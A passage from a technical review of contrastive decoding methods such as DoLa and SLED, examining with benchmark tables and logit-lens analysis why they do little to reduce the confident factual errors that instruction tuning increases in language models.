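The group compared five base models with their tuned versions. Each model answered 22,267 short questions by greedy decoding. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which is built from Wikidata entries and covers many obscure subjects, and 9,758 came from the quiz set TriviaQA. A program checked each answer against the names Wikidata lists for the correct answer.

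Here, an answer's confidence is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99 has a confidence of 0.956, the cube root of their product. A confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. Each cell below gives the base model's figure, then the tuned model's.

| Model | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
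| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 2,378 → 4,133 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,885 → 5,140 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,406 → 4,996 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,690 → 4,766 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,727 → 6,727 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold. Part of this rise reflects greater confidence overall, because the tuned models were also confident about more of their correct answers. The last column adjusts for this and still shows that confidence became a much worse guide to the truth. Two annotators read 500 of the confident errors and agreed that 493 were false, so faulty marking does not explain the result.

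The paper's tables are inconsistent on overall accuracy. The main results show a drop of 8 to 11 points after tuning, while an appendix that splits the results by question set shows a rise of 9 to 15 points. The counts of confident errors also differ, but both show at least a tenfold increase.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise in confident errors to the changed weights, not to the chat format usually used with tuned models, but their own figures fit that poorly. On LLaMA-3-8B, the base model made 18 confident errors, while the tuned model made 637 with its chat format and 108 when given a bare question. The bare prompt removed 85% of the rise on that model, 66% on Qwen3 8B and 49% on Mistral 7B. Even with the bare prompt, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the weights clearly matter. But changing the prompt removed far more confident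 errors than any decoding method the group tried, though it may also have lowered the model's confidence in correct answers.

Confident errors kept rising with each stage of training. The base model Llama 3.1 8B made 63. Tulu 3, a tuned version whose developers published the intermediate models, made 258 after training on example answers, 621 after preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers), and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reasoning models also go through this kind of reinforcement learning, so they may have the same problem, but the group did not specifically test one.

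### How a wrong answer becomes certain

The group applied the logit lens to Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B to see where in the model the certainty arises. At each layer they measured the margin, the top token's logit minus the runner-up's. In Mistral's 32 layers, the margin stayed at 0.3 or less through layer 26, so the top token was at most 1.35 times as probable as the runner-up. From about 85% of the way up, the margin grew past 4 within three layers, and a margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable.

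Confident correct answers showed the same pattern as confident errors. In the tuned Mistral model, the winning token took a lasting lead at layer 28.4 on average for errors and 27.3 for correct answers. The late widening is therefore normal when these models reach a confident answer, and after tuning it happens on many more wrong answers.

Because the gap between the wrong and right tokens' logits widens late, subtracting an earlier layer's logits barely changes it. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 times an earlier layer's logits from the final ones. If the wrong token leads the right one by 4 at the final layer and by 0.3 at the earlier layer, the new lead is 4 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 3.94. For the right token to win, the wrong one would have to lead by more than 20 at the earlier layer. Even at full strength, as in DoLa's log ratio, the lead only drops to 3.7.

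The correct token also often ranks far below the top token. On PopQA questions that the models got confidently wrong, its median rank was 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen. On TriviaQA, which has more familiar facts, the median rank was only 6 in Mistral and 5 in Qwen, so the correct token ranks far down mainly for obscure facts. Even when it ranked second to fifth, it typically trailed the top token by about 5 logits, which made it more than 100 times less probable.

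Some correct answers even fall in rank in the upper layers. Asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, Qwen3 8B answered Saskatoon, the province's largest city, with 98.7% confidence. The token for Regina, the correct answer, ranked second at layer 16 but fourteenth at the next-to-last layer. Layer contrast favours tokens whose probability rises through the layers, so it cannot recover Regina.

The hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, do contain some information about whether an answer is true. The group trained a simple classifier on Mistral 7B's hidden states for 2,000 confident correct answers and 2,000 confident errors. From layer 16 upwards, it scored the correct answer above the wrong one in 75% to 81% of pairs. This signal could be used to warn a user or trigger a refusal, but it does not supply the right answer, which a decoding method needs.

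The logit lens may also miss information that a layer contains. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether models could identify who leaves in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose correctly 51% of the time, about chance, while the best classifier on its hidden states reached 83%. In tuned models, the output matrix could decode the answer only about ten layers after a classifier could. This is preliminary evidence from 48 test items about grammar. If it holds for facts, the logit lens poorly captures what DoLa's earlier layer contains, and tuning makes this worse.

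### Layer contrast against the confident errors

Huang and colleagues then tried five remedies that need no retraining. A remedy passed only if it preserved at least 97% of the confident correct answers. An error counted as removed if the model instead gave the right answer, hedged or declined to answer. The main results are for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on 4,422 questions.

| Remedy | Confident errors | Reduction | Correct answers kept |
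| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 324 | – | 100% |
| Prompt that invites the model to admit doubt | 306 | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Second turn in which the model reviews its answer | 308 | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Majority vote over ten sampled answers | 302 | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Layer contrast | 297 | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Refusal when the model's entropy is high | 308 | 4.8% | 97.0% |

Layer contrast did best, but its 8.3% amounts to only 27 errors. The 97% rule also makes it look better than it would in ordinary use, where confident correct answers greatly outnumber confident errors. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave 4,996 confident correct answers and 596 confident errors. At the rates in the table, layer contrast would remove about 49 of those errors and spoil about 145 of the correct answers.

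The paper's appendix weakens the result further. It divides the same number of questions among four other models, half of them confident errors and half confident correct answers, and adds a control that reruns greedy decoding. The net gain below is the number of errors removed minus the number of correct answers spoiled.

| Model | Errors removed, greedy again | Errors removed, layer contrast | Correct answers kept, layer contrast | Net gain, greedy again | Net gain, layer contrast |
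| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.7% | 6.2% | 99.5% | +21 | +34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | 80.5% | +3 | −83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 99.0% | +17 | +14 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 0.5% | 2.2% | 98.3% | −3 | +2 |

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, so the control should have removed no errors. It probably removed some because the second run used a slightly different setup. The control accounts for much of layer contrast's apparent benefit. On the three models where layer contrast met the 97% rule, it beat the control by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. On each of the four models, at least one other remedy that met the rule removed more errors than layer contrast.

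A separate sweep of 24 settings, on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, did no better. Among the settings that met the rule, the best net gain was 2 to 4 answers out of 400. The largest net gain overall was 6, from a setting that contrasted layer 20 of Mistral and lost 8% of the correct answers. Subtracting 0.2 times the raw logits of Qwen's next-to-last layer preserved only 1% of the correct answers, but using normalised logits with the same layer and strength preserved all of them. The loss therefore probably came from the scale of the raw logits, not from contrasting layers in itself.

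The group's version of DoLa also differed from the original. It subtracted a fixed layer, two or four below the last, at a strength of 0.2, whereas the original chooses its layer afresh at every token and applies a plausibility constraint. The constraint would have made the method safer here, but even less useful. With α at 0.1, no rival token can survive once the top token's probability passes 1/1.1, or about 91%, so DoLa has to output the same token as greedy decoding. The original method would therefore leave confident answers unchanged, whether right or wrong, except possibly when the first token falls a little below 91% and the later ones are nearly certain.

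The result applies to a limited set of errors because the group selected confident ones, where any contrast is weakest. These made up only 5% to 16% of all wrong answers from the five tuned models. The rest came with lower confidence, so a contrast has more room to change them.

### Capping confidence during training

Because the margins come from training, Huang and colleagues propose to limit them there. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The training signal shrinks as the gap between the two grows, but it never reaches zero, so more training always widens the gap. The group's version stops the signal once the gap reaches a cap:

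cap = 3.8 · exp(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the original model's prediction for the first token, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The cap falls from 3.8 when the original model is certain (H = 0) to 1.4 when it gives every token equal probability (H = ln V). The model can therefore become very confident only where the original model was already partly confident.

On Mistral 7B, the capped version made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard preference training. This is not directly comparable to the 8.3% for layer contrast, which is measured against an unaltered model. The 35.3% gap appeared after eight passes through the training data, when standard training had raised confident errors from 1,615 to 2,409 and the capped version made 1,559. After one pass, the gap was 2.4%. Compared with the model before training, the cap reduced confident errors by 3.5% after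 eight passes and 8.4% after ten. By this measure, the cap and layer contrast are about equally weak, although they were tested on different models. The cap has a clear advantage over standard training in accuracy, which stayed at 47.6% through all ten passes with the cap but fell to 42.9% without it.

### Short questions of every kind

For the less confident errors, the best evidence comes from *PruneCD*, which used DoLa as a baseline on four small instruction-tuned models. It set α to 0.1, tried the lower and upper halves of the layers, and kept the better half for each test. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and TruthfulQA. Each cell gives the score in percent with greedy decoding, then with DoLa. The last two columns are for TruthfulQA answers that the models wrote themselves.

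| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA, MC1 | True | Informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.0 → 67.3 | 37.0 → 37.3 | 38.6 → 38.7 | 88.9 → 79.1 | 42.0 → 66.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 52.3 → 52.3 | 30.8 → 31.0 | 31.0 → 33.2 | 84.8 → 72.0 | 44.7 → 74.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 33.4 → 33.4 | 18.8 → 18.8 | 26.8 → 27.3 | 73.4 → 57.3 | 51.3 → 89.2 |
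| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.6 → 65.5 | 34.8 → 35.0 | 47.1 → 44.3 | 78.2 → 78.1 | 76.5 → 91.1 |

DoLa made almost no difference on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The largest change was 0.36 points, or 13 of 3,610 questions. These sets include uncertain answers as well as confident ones, so the other study's selection of confident errors cannot be the only reason layer contrast did so little there.

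DoLa changed the written TruthfulQA answers a lot, mostly by making the models decline less often. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. With DoLa, more answers were informative, but on the three Llama models fewer were true. DoLa also did not consistently make the informative answers more accurate. If every uninformative answer counts as true, the share of informative answers that were also true fell from about 73% to 69% on the 8B model and from 66% to 62% on the 3B model, but rose from 48% to 52% on the 1B model and from 72% to 76% on Mistral.

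The same paper offers an explanation for the flat results. Over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the earlier layer that DoLa chose in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, against 1.37 for the final layer. A uniform distribution over the model's 128,256 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76, so the earlier layer was almost uniform. On average, the two layers shared fewer than one of their top 25 tokens. Contrasting the final layer with a nearly uniform layer does not change the greedy answer, as happened with several of the base models that Da Silva and colleagues tested.

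DoLa's rule for choosing a layer made this worse. On TruthfulQA it overwhelmingly chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when it could use the upper half of the layers and layer 0 when it could use the lower half. Sakai and colleagues saw much the same on LLaMA-7B.

The group's own method gets its weaker prediction by skipping a few layers of the same model. This prediction had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, so it did contain something to contrast. The method still gained only 0.5 to 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 0.5 to 0.7 on Natural Questions. A more informative reference prediction therefore helps only a little, which suggests that these models often lack the knowledge to answer the questions they get wrong.

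Its much larger gains on written TruthfulQA answers have another source. On the 8B model, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 37% to 79%. The group explains that the model often wrote "I have no comment" followed by a short reason. The automatic judges marked such replies as both true and informative, although they did not answer the question.

### SLED on chat models and newer families

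SLED has a better record than DoLa on tuned models, but nearly all the evidence comes from its developers. Several of the fourteen models that improved with SLED in their original tests were chat versions. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy gains on tests including Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the last of which has questions that require two facts.

Rashtchian and Juan report gains from SLED on newer model families, including Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Mistral, and say that it helps both base and instruction-tuned models. Their headline gain of 16% is a best case, so it does not show what a typical user would gain. They report that SLED takes about 4% longer to decode than DoLa.

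Their example is the capital of British Columbia, where SLED raises Victoria over the better-known Vancouver. Regina and Saskatoon are a similar pair, but SLED would probably fail on them. At a rate of 1, SLED can narrow the gap between two tokens' logits by at most 2. In the Saskatoon case, the top token led its nearest rival by 4.35, and Regina was further behind. If Regina was still fourteenth at the final layer, a setting that adjusts only the top ten tokens would not change its logit. SLED can therefore correct errors when the logits are close, and instruction tuning leaves fewer of these cases.

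Other groups have had trouble running SLED on newer models. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) compares a new method with SLED. The researchers had to upgrade SLED's code to work with recent models and asked the original team for help reproducing its results. Their results on Llama 2 matched the published ones. They then chose SLED's two settings separately for each model with a grid search on school mathematics problems. An ordinary user with factual questions would have no such tuning to rely on, and settings that suit arithmetic may not suit facts.

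### An adaptation to FLAN-T5

The models discussed so far use a single stack of layers to read the prompt and write the answer. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned family from Google, uses one stack, the encoder, to read the prompt and another, the decoder, to write the answer. Every decoder layer also uses the encoder's output. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) adapted DoLa to this design in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* by contrasting only the decoder's layers.

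IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a required ending or a banned word, and does not test facts. On IFEval, DoLa raised the smallest model's score from 20.4% to 22.9% but lowered the next size's score from 26.4% to 23.0%. The large model stayed at about 27%, and the largest fell from 28.8% to 25.3%.

Two examples show why the results were mixed. One prompt required the word "lacking". In FLAN-T5-Large, that token ranked 3,992nd at layer 12, 1,156th at layer 16, 180th at layer 22 and fifth at the final layer. Because the token rose so late, the contrast lifted it to first place and the model followed the instruction. Another prompt asked for a blog post that ended with a set phrase. Without DoLa, the largest model wrote only the phrase, which passed the check. With DoLa, it wrote something closer to a blog post but left the phrase out. Sun and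 colleagues explain that the instruction was present in both the earlier and final layers, so the contrast left it largely unchanged and boosted the fluent prose that the last layers had added.

The same thing could happen with facts. If the model settles on a fact early, the fact is present in both layers, so the contrast doesn't favor it over a plausible phrase that appears late. Sun and colleagues got far better results by changing the hidden states directly. They added a fixed direction to one middle layer, which raised FLAN-T5-Large's score from 52.0% to 99.7% on a test where the model must end a familiar proverb in an unfamiliar way. They derived that direction from 100 examples of the same task, so the score measures how well a targeted fix can work on one known fault. They did not establish that the fix carries over to other instructions.

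## Tests on generated text: long answers and step-by-step reasoning

When a model writes its own answer instead of rating fixed ones, each token it picks becomes part of the text it continues from, so one bad choice can cause errors in the rest. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, which introduced a method called ActLCD, gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. James has four toys for the four dogs in his shelter, and then eight more dogs arrive. With DoLa, the model began by writing that James "needed 4 more toys" for the first four dogs. It based the rest of its calculation on that mistake and answered 29 instead of 33.

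The model also determines how much information its answer contains. If it includes only the claims it is most confident in, or declines to answer, a larger share of its claims will be true, but the reader learns less.

### How testers score written text

For long answers, the usual measure is atomic-fact precision, which, as in FActScore, is the share of an answer's single statements that a judge (usually another model) finds true. LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed answers that often run past a thousand tokens, adds a measure of quantity. Recall at 128 is the number of true statements divided by 128, and a combined score balances the two:

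F1@128 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a cautious answer contains 40 statements, 38 of them true, and a fuller answer contains 150, of which 120 are true. The cautious answer has higher precision (95% against 80%) but lower recall (30% against 94%), so its combined score is lower (45% against 86%). A method can therefore raise the combined score just by making the model write more.

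Short-answer tests such as TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA check whether a model can recall a single fact without a document. Testers often count an answer as correct if it contains one of the listed answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so it would show whether a method only changes how often the model declines to answer. None of the re-runs described below used SimpleQA.

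Most of the evidence on generated text comes from papers that propose a new decoding method and run DoLa or SLED for comparison. This evidence is weaker than a test by a group with no method of its own, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains a likely example of poor tuning. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, DoLa lowered Llama 2 13B's score from 79.1% to 49.2%. The score fell by about one point for Llama 2 7B and did not fall for Llama 3 8B. Such a large loss on only one of three models looks more like a badly chosen layer range than a general fault in DoLa.

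A gain for DoLa is more convincing than a loss when the paper reporting it proposes a competing method. A result near zero is harder to interpret, but it is more convincing when several groups get it on different tests.

### Long answers

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, ran DoLa on six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and GLM-4 families. In one test, the models listed five achievements of various computer scientists, and GPT-4 checked each item against Wikipedia. Accuracy under greedy decoding ranged from 16% for Llama 2 to 37% for Gemma 2. DoLa changed accuracy by −1.3 to +0.5 points. On 120 LongFact prompts, DoLa changed precision by at most 0.5 points and recall by at most 1.1.

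The group's own method improved all six models without giving them any new information. It samples several answers to a question, puts each one in front of a fresh copy of the prompt, and lets all the copies vote on each next token. With up to 16 samples, it raised Llama 3's accuracy on the achievements test from 26.6% to 42.0%. But even with four samples, it took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

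The ActLCD group also used 120 LongFact prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Four of their five models were instruction-tuned, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, was apparently the base version. The table gives precision in percent and the average number of true statements per answer, calculated from the published recall scores.

| Model | Precision, greedy | Precision, DoLa | Precision, SLED | True statements, greedy | True statements, DoLa | True statements, SLED |
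| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.7 | 85.2 | 84.2 | 118 | 107 | 101 |
| GLM-4 9B | 84.2 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 123 | 126 | 113 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.8 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 129 | 133 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 103 | 104 | 102 |

All precision scores changed by less than one point. The group reports a significant drop in precision with DoLa on some models, but the largest drop was 0.7 points, which could easily be noise on 120 prompts. The effect on length was clearer. SLED lowered recall on all five models, and on Llama 3.1 it produced about 17 fewer true statements per answer with no gain in precision. The group suggests that SLED tends to end answers early.

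The two papers report sharply conflicting results on the written version of TruthfulQA, although both used the DoLa implementation in Hugging Face's Transformers library. They have two models in common, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B. Each cell gives the score in percent with greedy decoding, then with DoLa. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Model | Study | True | Informative | Product |
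| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | Cheng and colleagues | 68.1 → 68.1 | 98.5 → 98.8 | 67.1 → 67.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ActLCD paper | 54.1 → 61.4 | 51.9 → 68.1 | 28.1 → 41.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | Cheng and colleagues | 58.5 → 59.0 | 97.8 → 97.6 | 57.2 → 57.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | ActLCD paper | 64.3 → 59.2 | 87.3 → 81.8 | 56.1 → 48.4 |

Under greedy decoding, the same Gemma model gave informative answers 98.5% of the time in one study and 51.9% in the other. The prompts or the judging must have differed a great deal, and that difference probably matters more than DoLa does. In the ActLCD tests, DoLa made answers much more informative on the three models that started between 52% and 67%. It added 3 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which started at 80%, and subtracted 5.5 on GLM-4, which started at 87%. Much of DoLa's gain here probably comes from fewer refusals, which it had also reduced in earlier tests.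 Fewer refusals may not explain everything, since the share of true answers also rose by 5 to 8 points on the same three models.

Chuang and colleagues' examples show DoLa both helping and hurting. When asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B answered July 4, 1776 under greedy decoding and the correct August 2 with DoLa. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it gave no comment under greedy decoding but claimed with DoLa that they make it harder to hide. GPT-4 also compared chatbot answers and judged DoLa's better, most clearly at 13B and 33B. This is weak evidence of factual accuracy, because GPT-4 may have favored detail or style.

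### Invented software packages

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. A program can easily check for these errors by looking up each name in the public registries. The ActLCD paper reports the share of invented names for nine models, four of them built for coding, on a benchmark of 5,000 Python and JavaScript tasks.

DoLa lowered the rate of invented packages in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and language and raised it in 10. Averaged over the nine models, the rate fell from 15.9% to 14.8% for Python and rose from 12.3% to 13.1% for JavaScript. Some models changed much more, in both directions. CodeGemma invented 12.9% of its JavaScript packages under greedy decoding and 22.4% with DoLa, while Gemma 2 went from 14.4% to 8.1%. DoLa's effect in Python did not reliably predict its effect in JavaScript. On Llama 3.1, it cut the Python rate by 6 points and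 raised the JavaScript rate by 6, and only the two DeepSeek models improved in both languages.

SLED changed the rate by more than 2 percentage points in only one case, Llama 3.1 in Python, where the rate fell from 23.0% to 19.0%.

### Short answers

DoLa barely changed accuracy on short factual questions. When Wu and colleagues ran it on Llama 2 7B, the share of correct answers moved from 18.17% to 18.14% on Natural Questions, from 41.07% to 41.10% on TriviaQA and from 13.68% to 13.65% on HotpotQA. SLED gained 0.2 percentage points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 1.2 on TriviaQA.

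Their own method gained 10 points on TriviaQA. It makes the reference prediction by blocking attention to punctuation in the lowest layers and to content words in the middle ones. The model normally answered "Baseball" when asked for Japan's most popular sport, but answered "Sumo" with this attention blocked. The method then favours answers that became less likely when attention was blocked. A 10-point gain on a recall test would be remarkable for any decoding method, so the result needs an independent re-run.

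*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of DoLa on larger and newer models, one using the lower half of the layers and the other using the upper half. It also tested model contrast on Llama 3 70B Instruct, paired with the 8B version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Greedy | 56.6 | 26.6 | 29.0 |
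| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DoLa, lower layers | 56.6 | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DoLa, upper layers | 56.5 | 26.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Greedy | 74.8 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | DoLa, lower layers | 74.7 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | DoLa, upper layers | 74.0 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Model contrast | 72.8 | 37.0 | 36.2 |

DoLa never raised scores by more than 0.2 points, and with the upper layers it lowered the 70B model's scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Model contrast lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on all three sets. The 8B and 70B models have learned many of the same facts, so subtracting the 8B model's predictions probably penalised correct answers that both would have given.

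On TruthfulQA, by contrast, contrasting the same two models raised the MC1 score from 49.6% to 57.8%. DoLa gained nothing on that test in the same table, so the group probably avoided the scoring mistake that had inflated DoLa's earlier results. Model contrast may well help a large model avoid popular misconceptions, since the small model is presumably more prone to them, but it may also make the large model worse at recalling facts.

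The gain in written answers on TruthfulQA is harder to accept. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 66.5% to 76.4%. But 53% of the greedy answers contained a refusal and 78% counted as informative, so at least 31% must have contained a refusal and still counted as informative. With model contrast, that minimum is 40%. It rose by about as much as the reported score, which suggests that the judge gave credit for refusals with an explanation attached, as happened in the *PruneCD* tests.

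Gema and colleagues built their own reference by switching off retrieval heads, the parts of a model that copy information from earlier in the text. Their method gained at most 0.4 points on these three recall tests, an improvement they acknowledge is marginal.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Models often answer hard questions better when prompted to write out their steps first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa this way on StrategyQA and GSM8K. They chose the layer range on a tenth of GSM8K's training questions and used it for both tests. DoLa improved seven of the eight scores. Two other groups have since tested DoLa on newer models. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy in percent under ordinary decoding, then with DoLa.

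| Study | Model | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-13B | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-33B | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-65B | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* | Mistral 7B | – | 43.6 → 46.6 |
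| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B | – | 15.0 → 10.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Baichuan 2 7B | – | 20.3 → 22.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | – | 55.4 → 49.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | – | 26.0 → 27.7 |
| ActLCD paper | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 → 69.2 | 56.0 → 56.2 |
| ActLCD paper | GLM-4 9B | 69.6 → 67.4 | 60.1 → 57.0 |
| ActLCD paper | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 73.5 → 71.0 | 53.2 → 51.1 |
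| ActLCD paper | Gemma 2 9B | 74.8 → 73.5 | 82.1 → 81.2 |
| ActLCD paper | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 69.7 → 70.6 | 70.4 → 66.2 |

In the newer tests, DoLa raised four of the ten GSM8K scores and lowered six, and the average loss was larger than the average gain. On StrategyQA, it raised two of five scores. Wu and colleagues found StrategyQA losses of 0.4 to 0.5 points on three more Llama models. The original gains have therefore not carried over to other model families. The ActLCD group compared the lower and upper halves of the layers on a validation set and found that the better half varied between models, even on the same task.

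DoLa's repetition penalty may do particular harm in arithmetic, because a solution to a word problem has to reuse the same numbers. Chuang and colleagues added the penalty, which lowers the score of any token already in the text, after finding that DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. A fair comparison would give greedy decoding the same penalty.

SLED did somewhat better than DoLa in the ActLCD tests. Compared with greedy decoding, it gained 0.4 to 0.8 points on GSM8K on four models and lost 1.4 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But the ActLCD group had chosen SLED's settings by their GSM8K scores, and the largest gain is about 11 of 1,319 questions. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they reported 69.0% even though another setting in their search reached 70.4%, the same as greedy decoding. In the same search, raising SLED's rate from 2 to 3 cut accuracy on Llama 3.1 from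 56.7% to 36.7%, and accuracy on Mistral fell almost as much.

ActLCD keeps DoLa's contrast but applies it only at some steps. The researchers had GPT-4o mark the false parts of answers, turned those marks into a label for every token, and trained a small network to switch the contrast on or off. The reward is largest for correctly leaving the contrast off, and the penalty is largest for failing to use it where the labels indicate it is needed. Accuracy rose on all five models, by 0.4 to 7.5 points on StrategyQA and 0.5 to 7.2 on GSM8K. At each step the method can choose only between the ordinary prediction and DoLa's, so these gains suggest that layer contrast helps at some tokens and hurts at others. The gains also depend on labelled data, which removes one of DoLa's main attractions. The example question in the labelling prompt comes from TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks used to test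 the method.

The group tested a switch that takes less compute, applying the contrast only where the model was confident. Accuracy on StrategyQA fell below that of greedy decoding on four of the five models at every threshold they tried.

DoLa can bring out a relevant fact without correcting the answer, as in a StrategyQA question about whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympic Games. Under greedy decoding, the model said that the Games are for athletes with disabilities but left out his cerebral palsy, and answered no. With DoLa, it mentioned the cerebral palsy, added that he does not compete in sports, and still answered no.

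### Model contrast and the claim about reasoning

"Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models" (Sean O'Brien and Mike Lewis, 2023) uses model contrast with an adjustable strength β. The weighting is the same as in context contrast, so the large model's preference always counts for more than the small model's.

Later tests support the claim for mathematics when the small model is weak enough. Zhu and colleagues used this formula with β at 0.5 and paired Llama 2 13B with a 1.3B model. Accuracy rose from 26.0% to 32.1% on GSM8K, and by 3 to 4 points on two other sets of mathematics problems. Shi, Yang and colleagues had also found gains when they paired base Llama 2 models with a 1.1B model, though the chat versions gained less. Zhu and colleagues had no small model that shared Baichuan 2 7B's vocabulary, so they used a copy of Baichuan 2 7B from earlier in its training,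 and the average gain was only 0.4 points.

Chuang and colleagues got the opposite result with the plain log ratio and LLaMA-7B as the partner. GSM8K accuracy fell from 16.7% to 9.1% at 13B, from 33.8% to 28.4% at 33B and from 51.2% to 44.0% at 65B. Both the formula and the partner differ from those in the successful tests, but the partner probably matters more, because the smaller partners they tried mostly brought accuracy back to the baseline.

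The gains in mathematics did not extend to questions that require several separate facts. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, Gema and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B answered 11.8% correctly from memory, and 20.2% when it wrote out its steps. Model contrast lowered the 20.2% to 17.2%, and DoLa left it unchanged. No contrastive method raised the score nearly as much as writing out the steps did.

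### Languages other than English

Zhu and colleagues argue that DoLa fails outside English because a model's earlier layers are not yet working in the language of the answer. When they applied the logit lens to Mistral 7B as it solved mathematics problems in Chinese, the most probable token was hardly ever Chinese until the last few layers. Chris Wendler and colleagues had earlier described how a model first processes the context, then forms a concept, and converts that concept into the target language only near its final layers.

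If this is right, the earlier layer gives nearly every plausible Chinese token a tiny probability, which again leaves little to contrast. The group tested DoLa on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. The table compares English with the average of the other ten languages and includes the group's alternative, explained below the table.

| Model | English, direct → DoLa | Other languages, direct → DoLa | Other languages, layer skipping |
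| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 45.6 → 46.0 | 22.4 → 22.8 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2 → 11.2 | 9.6 → 5.2 | 10.9 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 29.6 → 27.2 | 13.1 → 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.6 → 56.8 | 36.6 → 36.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.8 → 32.8 | 13.6 → 14.0 | 15.6 |

DoLa failed to help in the other languages, but it did no better in English, where four of the five scores fell, so a language mismatch cannot explain the failure. The logit lens also represents the earlier layers poorly in English, as the near-uniform predictions in Llama 3.1 showed, so the mismatch is probably one case of a wider problem.

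The alternative, layer skipping, gets its weaker prediction by leaving out about an eighth of the layers in the lower half of the model. This prediction still passes through the top layers, so it comes out in the right language. Layer skipping improved the average for the other languages on every model, by 1.4 to 4.7 points. A second version, which chooses the layers to skip by detecting a sharp fall in entropy, raised Mistral's average over all 11 languages from 24.5% to 28.7%. When the group also left out the top layers, the average dropped to 22.9%, which supports their view that those layers are needed. These tests measured mathematics, so DoLa may behave differently when a model recalls facts in another language.

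### Reasoning models

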